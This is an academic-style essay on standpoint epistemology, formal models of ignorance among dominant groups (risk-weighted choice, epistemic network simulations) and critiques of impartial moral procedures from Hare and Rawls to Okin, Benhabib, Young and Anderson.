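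This is a good argument against learning from lists, but people rarely master anything that way. A dermatologist can recognize a rash she has never had because she has seen hundreds of them, and someone who has spent years hearing harassment cases may recognize new kinds. Walter and Mossner reply that outsiders would be stuck if marginalized people stopped talking to them. They would, but a marginalized person also depends on others to tell her about anything beyond her own experience. Walter and Mossner also accept that people who share a form of oppression may disagree about whether a particular remark is an instance of it, so recognizing the pattern can't always settle the question.

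Walter and Mossner's discussion of emotion suggests a more direct way standpoint theory could bear on moral principles. The feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar uses the term "outlaw emotions" for feelings that conflict with what society has taught people to feel. For example, a woman may feel uneasy about a compliment from her boss while believing she ought to be flattered. Philosophers who treat their own intuitions as evidence have no good reason to ignore her unease. But Walter and Mossner also mention white supremacists who feel wronged by racial integration. The woman's unease is better evidence than their resentment because her boss is using his power over her, whereas integration takes away only a privilege they had no right to. Both feelings are sincere, so we need moral argument to see this difference.

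### Privilege as an excuse

If only oppressed people can understand oppression, everyone else has an excuse for not understanding it. Tilton calls this view the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis and argues that it follows from two claims that standpoint theorists have sometimes made:

1. Only marginalized people can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint face inescapable limits on what they can know about important matters.
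3. So socially dominant people face such limits.

Tilton's main example is *Down Girl* (2018), in which the philosopher Kate Manne sets out to explain how societies keep women in their place but concentrates on straight white women. Manne says that her privileged position limits what she can write about, and that if she went further she would "inevitably" make a mess of it. Tilton replies that Manne's position makes mistakes more likely, not inevitable. If mistakes were inevitable, nobody could blame privileged people for their ignorance, and the most marginalized people would have to do all the work of explaining their own oppression.

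Tilton supports this with the examples of two white feminists of the 1970s. Brownmiller, who later recorded Wood's story, published an influential book on rape in 1975 that repeated the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Angela Davis criticized her for it. But the historian Gerda Lerner had already attacked the myth in 1972. Being white may help explain Brownmiller's mistake, but it didn't stop Lerner from recognizing the myth as false.

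Walter and Mossner object that a thesis can have bad consequences and still be true. This is a fair reply to Tilton's worry about excuses, but not to the example of Lerner. Their view is consistent with that example, though, because they claim only that some knowledge is closed to outsiders, and they agree that privileged people are to blame if they don't try to learn the rest. The two sides therefore give a privileged philosopher much the same advice: read and listen to the people she is writing about, and question her own assumptions. They disagree about whether she could ever fully learn what those people know.

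A philosopher can't answer the charge of neglect by admitting her privilege. If her theory of fair wages ignores domestic workers, a footnote about her comfortable background doesn't improve the theory. Tilton acknowledges that the philosopher may have moral reasons to keep quiet, such as leaving room for others to speak, but whether she can know what she's talking about is a separate question.

### Differences within groups

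Critics say that standpoint theorists treat groups as uniform, a charge others made against Gilligan. A feminist standpoint depends on experiences that women share, but a Black cleaner and the white professor whose office she cleans may share few. The usual answer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that there are many standpoints. Collins and the writer bell hooks, for example, developed Black feminist versions of the theory. But the more finely we divide women into groups, the less each group can draw on experiences that many women have in common.

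The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus instead argues that if a woman can theorize about the oppression of women whose lives are very unlike hers, then differences in social position don't prevent understanding, so being a man shouldn't prevent it either. This fits Toole's view that a standpoint is open to anyone who does the work needed to achieve it.

Another answer is to treat social location as a rough guide to what people have experienced. A blog post from Cardiff University, *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), discusses whom we should consult about whether an action is a microaggression, a small slight that expresses prejudice. If we know only that one person belongs to an oppressed group and another doesn't, we should ask the member of the oppressed group, who is more likely to know. But if we learn that one member of a racial minority has suffered discrimination and another has avoided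 it, we should prefer the one who has suffered it, because experience is more closely tied to knowledge than group membership is.

This advice is sensible and doesn't assume that groups are uniform. It also makes the epistemic privilege thesis a claim about averages, which research could confirm for some groups and subjects and refute for others. The sociologist Jeong (2024) similarly describes the thesis as a claim that subjugation causes a greater capacity for inquiry, and complains that the existing literature defines it ambiguously.

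### Relativism and who decides

Relativists hold that whether a belief is true or justified depends on the standards of some group, with no neutral way to rank those standards. Standpoint theorists' claim that all knowledge is socially situated seems to invite relativism, but people's social position can affect what they notice without affecting what is there. The stairs in Elliot's example block a wheelchair whether or not the people who walk up them notice. Ashton, in *Relativising Epistemic Advantage*, nevertheless argues that standpoint theory is unavoidably relativist, while Wylie thinks relativism is no more of a threat to it than to other theories that treat knowledge as social.

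Relativism about moral standards would be a serious problem for critics of elite ethics, because the scientist at Cornell could reply that his behavior was wrong only by Wood's standards and acceptable by his own.

The philosophers Helen Longino and Susan Hekman raise a related difficulty, known as the bias paradox. If nobody can judge from a neutral position, how can standpoint theorists say that marginalized standpoints are better than others? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by Kristina Rolin, who denies that we need a neutral foundation. In any dispute, people can start from beliefs that neither side currently has reason to doubt, and question them later if a reason comes up. Wood and the claims official, for instance, could both have accepted that someone who leaves a job because of intolerable conditions deserves benefits, and then discussed whether her conditions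 were intolerable.

This answers the paradox where the two sides share enough beliefs to argue from, but it doesn't tell us who has achieved a standpoint. Toole and Tilton both regard that question as difficult and leave it for later work. Suppose some women meet every week to compare their marriages and conclude that wives are happiest when they obey their husbands. Toole says consciousness-raising frees people from the influence of ideology, so she would presumably deny that these women have raised their consciousness. If her only reason is that they reached the wrong conclusion, then people with a feminist standpoint know better by definition. Kohlberg had the same problem when he put his own moral theory at the top of his scale.

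We can judge the group by other criteria, such as whether its members have listened to women who left their husbands, whether anyone can disagree without losing her friends, and whether obedient wives in other places are in fact happier. A conservative and a feminist could both accept these tests, which would tell us a good deal about whether the group is right about happiness. But a feminist may think that a husband has no right to his wife's obedience even if she enjoys giving it. To support that claim, the feminist would still need a moral argument that the women in the group could consider.

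## Formal models of ignorance among the powerful

Standpoint theorists try to explain why people with little power might know more about some subjects than powerful people do. Charles Mills asked why powerful people know less. In a 2007 essay, he defined white ignorance as "a non-knowing that is not contingent" (quoted in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare), meaning that white racism or white domination has to play a crucial part in causing it. For example, if a white American doesn't know that the government once refused home loans to Black families, and the reason is that his school's textbooks left it out, he has white ignorance even if he isn't racist. If he can't name the capital of Mongolia, that is ordinary ignorance.

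Philosophers have since built formal models of how ignorance like this could arise and how it affects people's beliefs. The people in these models are very simple, so the models are better evidence that a mechanism is possible than that it is common.

### Turning down free information

Kinney and Bright's *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* cites a 2016 poll in which 88 percent of Black Americans but only 50 percent of white Americans believed that the police treat Black people less fairly than white people. Evidence of unfair treatment is easy to find, so it is puzzling that so many people haven't taken it in. Some may refuse to look, and others may reason badly. *Knowing Better* (2024) argues that people often benefit from such ignorance without willing it. Kinney and Bright add that someone who reasons well and has no prejudice may still prefer not to know.

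This conflicts with a well-known result that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1967. If people choose whatever has the highest expected value, meaning the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, free information can never make their prospects worse, because they can ignore it.

Good's result doesn't hold for everyone who dislikes risk. The American philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory on which it can be rational to give bad outcomes extra weight. For a choice with three possible outcomes, its formula for risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is:

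REU = v₁ + R(p₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + R(p₃) × (v₃ − v₂)

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the values of the outcomes from worst to best, p₂ is the probability of getting at least v₂, and p₃ is the probability of getting v₃. People start from the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that the risk function R assigns to the chance of getting it. If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p², a 50 percent chance of an improvement counts as only 25 percent, so a person would rather have $1 for certain than toss a coin for $2 or nothing.

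Kinney and Bright apply the formula to John, a white man who needs to take a train. A ticket costs $50. He could borrow his roommate's pass for free, but if an inspector looks at it closely, John will have to pay a $250 fine. He thinks there is an 80 percent chance that inspectors treat everyone alike, in which case they would catch him half the time. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they favor white passengers, in which case they would catch him only 10 percent of the time. He therefore puts his chance of being fined at 42 percent and plans to buy a ticket.

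Now suppose John can find out for free whether inspectors favor white passengers. He will use the pass if they do and buy a ticket if they don't. Before he finds out, he therefore has a 2 percent chance of losing $250, an 80 percent chance of paying $50 and an 18 percent chance of traveling for free.

- Expected value of finding out: 0.02 × (−250) + 0.80 × (−50) + 0.18 × 0 = −$45
- REU of finding out, with R(p) = p²: −250 + 0.98² × 200 + 0.18² × 50 = −$56.30

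If John doesn't find out, he is left with the $50 ticket. Someone who cared only about expected value would pay up to $5 for the information, while John would pay up to $6.30 to avoid it. He weights the 18 percent chance of a free ride at only about 3 percent and the 2 percent chance of a fine at about 4 percent.

If John learned that inspectors favored white passengers, he would use the pass, because its REU would then be −$47.50. He stays ignorant so that he won't be tempted. The result assumes that he wouldn't keep a resolution to buy a ticket anyway, since keeping it would make the information harmless. Kinney and Bright acknowledge that the philosopher Johanna Thoma has objected to applying Buchak's theory to sequences of decisions, and they don't claim that the theory is correct. They need only a sensible theory of rational choice on which people sometimes refuse free information.

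John's race matters because a passenger of color, Kelly, would be inspected closely often enough that she would buy a ticket whatever she learned, so she has no reason to avoid the information, even if she dislikes risk exactly as much as he does.

### What the train example leaves out

Kinney and Bright conclude that diversity training may be a poor way to reduce inequality, because even people who feel no guilt or hostility may have reasons to ignore the information. They recommend redistributing resources directly instead. A possible explanation is weak support for these conclusions, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people refuse free information to avoid being tempted into risks, or whether members of dominant groups overestimate their own risks more than others do.

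John's ignorance also does no harm on the train, where it makes him pay his fare. It does harm only if it affects how he votes or whom he hires. And much of the ignorance Mills had in mind doesn't keep anyone from a tempting gamble. A white man who learned that his grandfather's Black neighbors couldn't get mortgages would have no new bet to take, so the model can't explain why he never learned it. Shame might explain it, and Kinney and Bright accept that people often avoid such information because it is unpleasant.

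### How much depends on John's numbers

In *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*, Yong applies the same numbers to a different story. John sees a passenger called Al shouting racial slurs at a woman called Stacey. Walking away has a value of −50, because John cares what happens to her. If he steps in, he may stop the abuse (0) or Al may turn on him too (−250). If Al respects white people more, he is less likely to attack John. John's ignorance of Al's bias now harms Stacey, because he would help her if he knew of it.

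John considers the information just as he is about to decide. Most people who come across a leaflet about helping victims of harassment are not in the middle of an incident and may never be. If p is John's estimate of the chance that he will face one, and his other numbers stay the same, the value to him of the information works out as:

value of learning = 10p − 16.3p²

When p is 1, this is −6.3, as on the train. When p is 0.5, it is about +0.9, and John would slightly prefer to learn. He avoids the information only when p is above about 0.61.

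The result also depends on what John already believes. If he initially thought bias was 50 percent likely, rather than 20 percent, he would avoid the information only when p was above about 0.73. Someone who already suspects that he is privileged is therefore more willing to learn about it than someone who doubts it and is more likely to go on doubting.

Whether John wants the information also depends on his risk function. With R(p) = p^1.1, which represents slight risk aversion, he would want it even when he was certain to use it. Greater risk aversion can also remove the reason to avoid information, although Yong thinks that more risk-averse people avoid it in at least as many situations as less risk-averse people do. With R(p) = p³, the roommate's pass would be worth −$67.75 to John even if he knew that inspectors favored him. He would buy a ticket whatever he learned, so he would have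 no reason to avoid the information. In the original example, John refuses the information only if the exponent is between about 1.3 and 2.1.

Yong suggests teaching people about privilege early, or through games, when they aren't facing a decision that this knowledge would affect. This is reasonable to try, but Yong admits it is as untested as the model. Yong's calculations do weaken the case for giving up on education, because that case relied on a result that a modest change in the numbers can reverse.

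### Two groups learning from each other

Unlike John, who avoids evidence, other people hear it and dismiss it because of who is speaking. Mills gave the example of Kant, who considered a Black carpenter's remark and then wrote that the man's color was "a clear proof that what he said was stupid". Wu (2022) used computer simulations in *Epistemic advantage on the margin* to study what happens to everyone's beliefs when one group dismisses another's evidence in this way.

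In the simplest version, between 3 and 18 agents have to find out which of two options is better. They might be doctors comparing an old drug with a new one.

1. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B really succeeds somewhat more often, say 60 percent of the time, but the agents know only that its rate is either 60 or 40 percent. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief that B is better.
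2. In every round, each agent tries the option that currently seems better to her and sees whether it succeeds.
3. The agents share their results. Marginalized agents learn from everybody's results, and dominant agents learn only from those of their own group.
4. The rounds continue until beliefs settle.

The agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which tells them how strongly a result should count. Suppose an agent is 70 percent confident that B is better, and B then succeeds once:

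new belief = (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78

If B fails, her confidence drops to about 0.61. She learns nothing about B from A's results, since everyone already knows how often A succeeds. If all the agents give up on B, nobody produces more evidence about it, and they never discover their mistake.

Wu ran the simulation 10,000 times for each combination of settings, such as community size and how much better B was. She measured how often each group ended up believing the truth, how quickly it got there, and how often it chose the better option along the way. The marginalized group did better on all three. Sometimes it settled on the truth while the dominant group settled on the false belief. The dominant group couldn't stay alone in believing the truth, because marginalized agents would keep seeing its good results with B and eventually change their minds.

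Wu's dissertation, *Those Who Know Better* (2023), also gives figures for a harder version, in which twelve agents start without knowing either option's success rate and the rates are 50 and 49 percent. This version is about scientists who keep their results from outsiders, but results pass between the groups in the same way as when one group ignores the other.

| Marginalized agents, out of 12 | Marginalized group finds the better option | Dominant group finds the better option |
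|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61% | 57% |
| 6 | 63% | 56% |
| 8 | 67% | 55% |

If everyone learns from everyone, the community finds the better option 58 percent of the time. Ignoring people therefore leaves the dominant group slightly worse off, and the people it ignores gain more than the group loses. The differences are small when there are few marginalized agents.

### Why being ignored could help

The marginalized group does better than people who get less evidence, as one would expect. More surprisingly, it also does better than a community in which everybody listens, even though its members receive no more evidence than that community's members do.

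The Zollman effect explains this. In 2007 the American philosopher Kevin Zollman found that communities whose members have fewer connections reach the truth more often, though more slowly. Suppose that B happens to fail several times at first. If everyone sees every result, everyone may abandon B. Dominant agents who don't take in the marginalized group's failed trials are more likely to keep trying it. If B then starts to succeed, the marginalized agents see those successes and benefit by returning to it. Later researchers found that the Zollman effect appears mostly when the options are hard to tell apart, and Wu's comparison with the fully connected community is likewise less reliable when the problem is easy.

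Wu ran another version in which the dominant group discounts what marginalized people say without ignoring it completely, as dominant groups often do. A dominant agent who is 70 percent confident becomes 74 percent confident instead of 78 if she gives a marginalized colleague's good result half its proper weight. Since every result still changes her confidence a little, both groups end up with the same belief, but the marginalized group gets there sooner. In a third version, agents mostly have contact with their own group. Marginalized agents still reach the truth more often, even when they have fewer contacts than dominant agents, but they are no longer reliably faster.

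This does not justify ignoring people. Wu points out that doing so is unjust and that the community as a whole reaches the truth less often when the dominant group completely ignores the other.

### Where the simulations apply

Marginalized agents in Wu's model have no special experience of oppression and reason in the same way as everyone else. They gain an advantage because they learn from the dominant group's results, while that group ignores theirs and so takes longer to settle on an option. A maid who overhears her employers' conversations while they pay no attention to hers might be in this position. In a commentary published with Wu's post *Modeling Injustice in Epistemic Networks*, Zollman notes that the model doesn't apply to people who are shut out of education and so never see the dominant group's evidence. If a dominant group learns from everyone's results but doesn't share its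 own, it gets the advantage instead. Wu thinks companies may gain in this way when their scientists read academic research and keep their own results secret.

The groups are also uniform. Every dominant agent ignores every marginalized agent, and nobody belongs to both groups. McGoey (2024), in *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology*, criticizes the concept of white ignorance for treating white people as all alike, and emphasizes what poor white people share with poor people of color. A poor white woman might ignore her Black neighbor while her employer ignores her, but Wu's model can't represent someone in both positions. Researchers haven't measured how much testimony real groups ignore, so the percentages in the table aren't estimates for any actual society.

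All of these models concern facts, such as how often an inspector checks passes or which drug works better. Wu's agents can correct a mistaken belief about an option because it keeps succeeding or failing regardless of what they believe. Two philosophers who disagree about whether a rich man must give up his theater tickets could not settle the question by observing results of this kind. Kinney and Bright assume, rather than derive from their model, that morality typically requires people to become aware of their privilege, because the knowledge helps to dismantle unfair arrangements. The models are relevant to ethics mainly where a moral theory goes wrong because its author is mistaken about the facts, for instance in supposing that courts treat everyone alike.

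### Better knowers or better groups

The sociologist Tay Jeong separates two explanations of how including marginalized people improves inquiry, which recent standpoint theorists have tended to mix.

- **Epistemic advantage.** Oppression, together with the political activity through which people come to understand it, makes people better inquirers. They may have more evidence, for instance because they know both their own world and that of the people above them. A group improves by recruiting them because they are more capable.
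- **Epistemic diversity.** People with different backgrounds have different biases, which are less likely to combine into a shared mistake. They also have different evidence and notice different assumptions. A group improves because its members complement one another, and none of them has to be more capable than the rest.

Jeong thinks the claim of advantage competes with the claim of diversity only in a strong form. On the strong claim, if two researchers have the same money, training and contacts, the one from an oppressed background will tend to do better work across a whole field, such as the study of poverty, than the one from a privileged background. The weaker claim, that oppression helps people notice some things others miss, is much easier to believe, but Jeong regards it as part of the case for diversity.

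Wu presents her simulations as support for the idea that marginalized groups have an advantage, but the advantage has more to do with diversity. Her marginalized agents do well because they can see everyone's results and different options stay in use for longer, not because they are more able. A dominant agent who began to listen to everyone would get the same evidence.

The difference matters when a philosophy department is hiring. If the department prefers a candidate from a poor family because she is likely to be a better philosopher, a colleague can reply that it should judge the candidates' work and ignore their families. That reply fails if the department wants someone who will question what its members all take for granted, since she can do this without having the best record. The department then has to ask which differences in background matter. Students in Philadelphia and Brazil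 largely agreed about the family that ate its dog, so a department that hired professors' children from several continents might still hear few new judgments.

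## Whether imagining other people's positions can correct for a narrow base

Many moral philosophers have thought that a theorist's background doesn't matter as long as she reasons carefully, using a procedure that gives her own position no special weight. A researcher who runs a drug trial may badly want the drug to work, but she can't favor it if she doesn't know which patients took it. If moral reasoning works in a similar way, a rich man and his cook should arrive at the same principles, and it hardly matters that most philosophers have lived more like the rich man. A philosophy department full of professors' children would then have less need of colleagues from other backgrounds.

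### Trading places

The most familiar procedure of this kind is the Golden Rule, which tells you to treat others as you would want them to treat you. Its results depend on what the person using it wants. A man who loves practical jokes would be happy for people to play them on him, so the rule would let him play them on others. Kant complained that a criminal could use the rule against the judge, since the judge wouldn't want to go to prison either.

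Defenders of slavery exploited the same weakness in the Golden Rule. In 1822 Richard Furman, a Baptist minister, wrote to the governor of South Carolina that a father who wants his son to obey him doesn't have to obey his son. By the same reasoning, a master didn't have to free his slaves just because he would want freedom in their place. Furman was right that the rule needs some account of which desires count, but he based his account on a social order that he believed God had established.

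The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that moral reasoning requires imagining oneself in other people's positions. He held that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that whoever makes one about a situation must make the same judgment about every situation exactly like it, whoever occupies each position. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagined a creditor who wants to put his debtor in prison and who also owes money to somebody else. If the creditor says that he ought to imprison his debtor, he must agree that his own creditor ought to imprison him. Since he can't accept that, he has to withdraw the judgment. Hare added that the second creditor doesn't need to exist, because the man only has to imagine being his debtor, with the debtor's wants instead of his own.

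In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that if I fully grasp how much you want your suffering to stop, I will want just as strongly that it should stop if I were in your place. I can then weigh everyone's preferences as though they were all mine, which leads to a form of utilitarianism.

Hare's method depends on fully grasping the other person's situation, which he knew nobody manages completely. He used the name "archangel" for an imaginary being with perfect information and no bias, and said that human beings fall short of it to different degrees. He was better prepared than most philosophers to imagine forced labor, because the Japanese army had captured him in 1942 and made him work on the Burma railway. Readers without such experience have to rely on other people's reports or on guesses.

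### Smith's spectator and Sen's strangers

The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith thought that we judge our own conduct by imagining how a fair and well-informed observer, an "impartial spectator", would see it. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he also described how badly custom can distort moral judgment. The ancient Greeks left unwanted babies to die, and Smith noted that even Plato and Aristotle approved.

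Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, uses Smith to criticize Rawls. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he distinguishes closed impartiality, in which people consider the members of their own society fairly, from open impartiality, in which they must also consider how things look to outsiders. A government might be fair to all its citizens when it decides whether to subsidize their cotton, yet never consider the farmers abroad who will go out of business as a result. Outsiders may also notice a prejudice that every citizen shares, as a visitor to ancient Athens might have been shocked by infanticide.

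Sen's version is an improvement, but only for people who find out what outsiders think. An Athenian who imagined a stranger's reaction would probably have imagined a stranger with Athenian opinions. Still, imagination can sometimes take people well beyond the opinions of their own society. Smith had never been to Africa and wrote at the height of the British slave trade, yet he said that enslaved Africans had a greatness of soul that their masters could hardly conceive of.

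### What the veil of ignorance removes

Rawls made ignorance of one's own position part of the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains why by comparing the people behind his veil of ignorance with those in John Locke's seventeenth-century version of the social contract, who know exactly who they are. Locke assumed that women, and men without enough property, would rationally give up an equal say in government to gain the benefits of living under one. Richer men could hold out for terms that suited them, but people behind the veil can't do this because they don't know their own circumstances.

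The economist John Harsanyi preferred a thinner veil. His chooser knows everybody's circumstances and desires but doesn't know which of these people she will be. He argued that she would choose the society with the highest average welfare. Rawls objected to letting existing desires in, because an unjust society may have produced them. If most people in a segregated town would hate to share a swimming pool with their Black neighbors, a chooser who counts everyone's desires has to count these too, unless some other principle excludes them. Rawls's parties therefore don't know what anyone in particular wants, only general facts about subjects such as psychology and economics.

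A theorist's own position can still influence their reasoning through these general facts. In a blog post, the philosopher Glenn Peoples asks whether a lecturer's opinion about climate change would count as general information because the lecturer thinks the evidence supports it. The same question arises about opinions on poverty. A theorist who believes that courts treat everyone alike, or that most poor people are lazy, will treat that belief as a fact about how societies work, even behind the veil.

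### Getting the worst position wrong

Suppose Clara has to choose between two societies, each divided into three groups of equal size, without knowing which group she will belong to. She has never met anybody from the poorest group in Society A, and she imagines their lives are much better than they are.

| | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A, as Clara imagines it | 40 | 60 | 90 | 63.3 |
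| Society A, as it is | 15 | 60 | 90 | 55 |
| Society B | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |

Clara follows the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as Rawls thought people behind the veil would have good reason to do. She compares 40 with 30 and picks Society A. If she had known the truth, she would have compared 15 with 30 and picked Society B. She didn't favor herself, and she would still have picked Society A if she had known for certain that she would end up at the bottom.

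Someone who follows Harsanyi and compares averages would choose Society A either way, because 63.3 and 55 are both higher than 50. Here the best-off group's 90 makes up for the mistake about the worst-off, but averages aren't generally safer. If Clara had also overestimated the middle group, which was really at 40, Society A's true average would be 48.3, and comparing averages would have misled her too. Still, maximin is especially sensitive to mistakes about the worst-off group, which is usually the one philosophers know least about.

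Rawls could reply that his parties compare primary goods, such as income and rights, rather than welfare. Anyone can look up income statistics, so Clara would be less likely to go wrong. But somebody still has to decide what to count and how. If a formula counts the hours a mother spends lifting her disabled son as leisure, Clara will still get a false picture of the mother's life.

In 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments in which participants judged other people's thoughts or feelings, for example by telling real smiles from fake ones or predicting a spouse's opinions. Telling participants to put themselves in the other person's place made their judgments less self-centered but no more accurate. Letting them talk to the other person did improve accuracy. These were small, everyday judgments, but it's hard to see why imagining a stranger's poverty accurately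 would be any easier.

Some people are also harder to imagine than others. *Resisting Empathy Bias with Pragmatist Ethics* (Kidder, 2019) discusses evidence that people feel less empathy for someone merely because they see that person as belonging to another group. The veil hides Clara's group from her, but the philosopher reasoning on her behalf still belongs to a group and may share this bias.

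### Heads of families

Rawls's own use of the original position shows what a procedure can miss. As O'Neill noted, he made the parties heads of families for the sake of the next generation. The American philosopher Jane English had already shown in 1977 what this could hide. If every family would be richer when the women who bear children also did all the work of raising them, each head of a family would have a reason to agree to this, even if it left many of the women with no chance of a career.

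Okin (2004), in *Justice and Gender*, describes the consequences of this assumption. Rawls listed the family among the basic institutions to which his principles apply. He explained how the principles apply to the others, such as the constitution and the economy, but never asked whether the usual division of work between husbands and wives was fair. When he discussed how children acquire a sense of justice, he assumed that their families were just. He also left sex off his list of what the veil of ignorance hides, and added it only in 1975.

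The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* defends Rawls by pointing out that he wrote "heads" in the plural, so he may have meant both parents. Even if he did, a husband or wife who speaks for a whole family is not choosing as an individual who might do badly within it. Rawls later protected future generations in another way, by letting the parties assume that earlier generations had followed the same principles they were about to choose.

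Okin used Rawls's own veil of ignorance to repair his theory. She dropped his assumption that the people behind it choose as heads of families, and let each choose as an individual who doesn't know whether they will be a man or a woman. Someone who might turn out to be a mother without an income would want subsidized child care, flexible working hours, and leave for parents of either sex. For couples who preferred a traditional arrangement, that person would want employers to split the earner's paycheck equally between husband and wife, and both households to have the same standard of living if the couple divorced.

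Rawls eventually agreed with most of these proposals. But he maintained that his principles don't apply directly to life inside the family, any more than they apply to how a church or university runs itself. Okin replied that nobody chooses to be born into a particular family, and that divorce is nothing like moving to another university.

The repair was simple, which supports the view that impartial procedures can correct their users' mistakes. Yet Rawls had the veil of ignorance for years and didn't use it this way. Feminists were already campaigning about housework and child care when his book came out, and it was women who applied the veil to these issues. Even then, some readers didn't see the point. When Okin submitted an early version of her argument to *Ethics* in 1986, a referee accepted that Rawls's theory excluded women but complained that she had said nothing significant about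 "the theory itself". Okin wondered whether a critic of a theory that excluded men would have received the same answer.

Okin's version of the original position has gaps too. Jaggar (2015), in *On Susan Moller Okin's “Reason and Feeling in Thinking about Justice”*, reports objections that it misses injustices to women that involve class, race, disability or sexual orientation. Philosophers who use the original position have to sort people into groups before they can ask which group is worst off, and Jaggar points out that the method includes no principled way to do so. They could add a missing group, but only after someone mentioned it. Jaggar also notes that in her later work Okin quietly stopped using the original position and put more weight on discussions with actual people.

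Rawls's theory of international justice raises a similar problem. He imagined a second original position whose members represent whole peoples, and critics objected that the members should represent individuals instead. A representative who doesn't know which people she speaks for has reason to protect all of them from invasion, but less reason to ask how each treats its own poor.

### The generalized and the concrete other

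Benhabib argues in *The Generalized and the Concrete Other* that procedures like Rawls's and Hare's have a deeper fault. We can think of another person as a generalized other, a rational being with the same rights and duties as ourselves, or as a concrete other, an individual with a particular history, character and needs. She thinks that Rawls and Kohlberg consider only the generalized other, and that this makes their procedures incoherent as well as cold.

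Her reason is that anyone who applies Hare's test has to decide whether two situations are alike. Suppose two employees come to work an hour late, one because she overslept and the other because she had to take her mother to the hospital. A manager who knows only that they have the same contract and arrived at the same time will think the cases are alike and treat them identically. Benhabib says that behind the veil, people's differences become irrelevant, and the other person turns into "an empty mask that is everyone and no one".

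Okin replies that the parties in Rawls's original position are identical only while they are choosing. They know that the people they turn out to be will differ in many ways, so they have to look for principles that each of those people could accept. She thinks real people can't do this without empathy and a willingness to listen, so an ethic of care is already built into Rawls's theory. Jaggar thinks that Okin has answered critics who mistook the parties for Rawls's picture of human nature, but not the care ethicists, who don't count concern for people in general as care.

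Benhabib's objection is strongest against people who use general procedures to make individual decisions, as the manager does. A tax office can't know the histories of millions of people, and a taxpayer may be glad that the official handling her case doesn't know her accent or religion. But whoever writes the company's rules about lateness needs to know that some employees look after elderly parents. Benhabib proposes keeping the generalized other and letting the people concerned explain their own situations. She adapts this idea from discourse ethics, in which a norm's validity depends on whether those affected could agree to it in free discussion.

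### Young's case against impartiality

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young wanted to give up the ideal of impartiality altogether. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she argued that nobody can reason from no position at all, and that people who try end up treating their feelings and attachments as mere distortions. She also thought the ideal helps people in authority justify their power. As Biroli summarizes the argument, impartiality makes injustices look natural by presenting privileged groups' point of view as universal. If the members of a hospital board believe they can see everybody's side, they may not think it necessary to ask the nurses.

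Okin mentions some evidence that professional training doesn't remove the effects of position, though Rawls thought that judges could know everything about themselves without being any less just. Nancy Crowe studied twenty years of decisions by three-judge panels in American federal courts and found that Republican men had a 28 percent chance of voting for a woman who complained of sex discrimination, compared with 53 percent for Republican women. This difference doesn't show which judges were right more often, and the men and women may have differed in other ways. But they can't all have been applying the law as a perfectly impartial judge would.

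One reply to Young is that an ideal can be useful even if nobody fully achieves it. No carpenter cuts a perfectly straight edge, but trying to produces better tables. Young could answer that a carpenter can check the edge against a ruler, while the board members may feel impartial when they are not. In some of Eyal and her colleagues' experiments, people who imagined another person's perspective became more confident in their judgments but not more accurate.

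In 1989 the American philosopher Marilyn Friedman suggested that, since we can't tell when we have become fully impartial, we should set the more modest aim of looking for particular biases and trying to remove them one at a time. Okin's criticism of Rawls is a good example, because she didn't need a perfectly neutral theory to recognize that his favored husbands.

Young also faces a paradox, because she rejects impartiality for not being impartial. Biroli notes that Okin, by contrast, thought we could keep Rawls's impartiality and still examine what happens in private life. Young shows that a decision isn't impartial just because the person who made it tried to be. She has a good case for making the board ask the nurses, even if its members think they already know the answer.

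### The Golden Rule and American slavery

Moral philosophers rarely test their procedures against history, but Anderson (2015) does so in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, which examines the American debate over slavery. White abolitionists used the methods that philosophers still recommend, appealing to principles such as the equality of all human beings before God and asking slaveholders to imagine being slaves. Anderson argues that this did little to change the slaveholders' minds. Both sides accepted the Golden Rule but disagreed about how to apply it, as Furman's letter illustrates. Reflective equilibrium could not settle the dispute either, because many white people on both sides began from racist assumptions.

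Slaveholders also had a false picture of the lives that abolitionists asked them to imagine. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson describes the many volumes in which slaveholders claimed that enslaved people were content, and better off than workers in the North, whom employers dismissed whenever business was bad. A slaveholder who believed this could imagine himself in an enslaved person's place and find nothing wrong. He made Clara's mistake, but he profited from it and could have checked his belief by asking people who had escaped.

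Opponents of slavery made mistakes of this kind too. The French philosopher Condorcet believed that slavery violated universal human rights, but he wanted to free most enslaved people only after decades. According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, he imagined that if freed sooner they would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Anderson points out that he demanded equal rights for women immediately, and she concludes that he was biased. He may also have been looking for a plan that slave owners would accept, as other supporters of gradual emancipation were, but this doesn't explain why he thought that men who had whipped and robbed people were qualified to teach them responsibility.

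### Contention

Anderson thinks contention did more than argument to change people's minds about slavery. She uses "contention" to mean actions that reject the rules others have imposed and make it difficult to carry on as usual. Enslaved people, for example, ran away, broke tools, left plantations without permission and fought in wars.

The actions of oppressed people gave those in power information they couldn't have got by imagining themselves in someone else's place. Enslaved people kept escaping to the North, but free workers didn't travel south and ask to be slaves. This was strong evidence against the claim that slaves lived better than free workers did. White abolitionists tended to think of slavery mainly as cruelty and to offer pity, and their Black allies corrected them by demanding equal rights.

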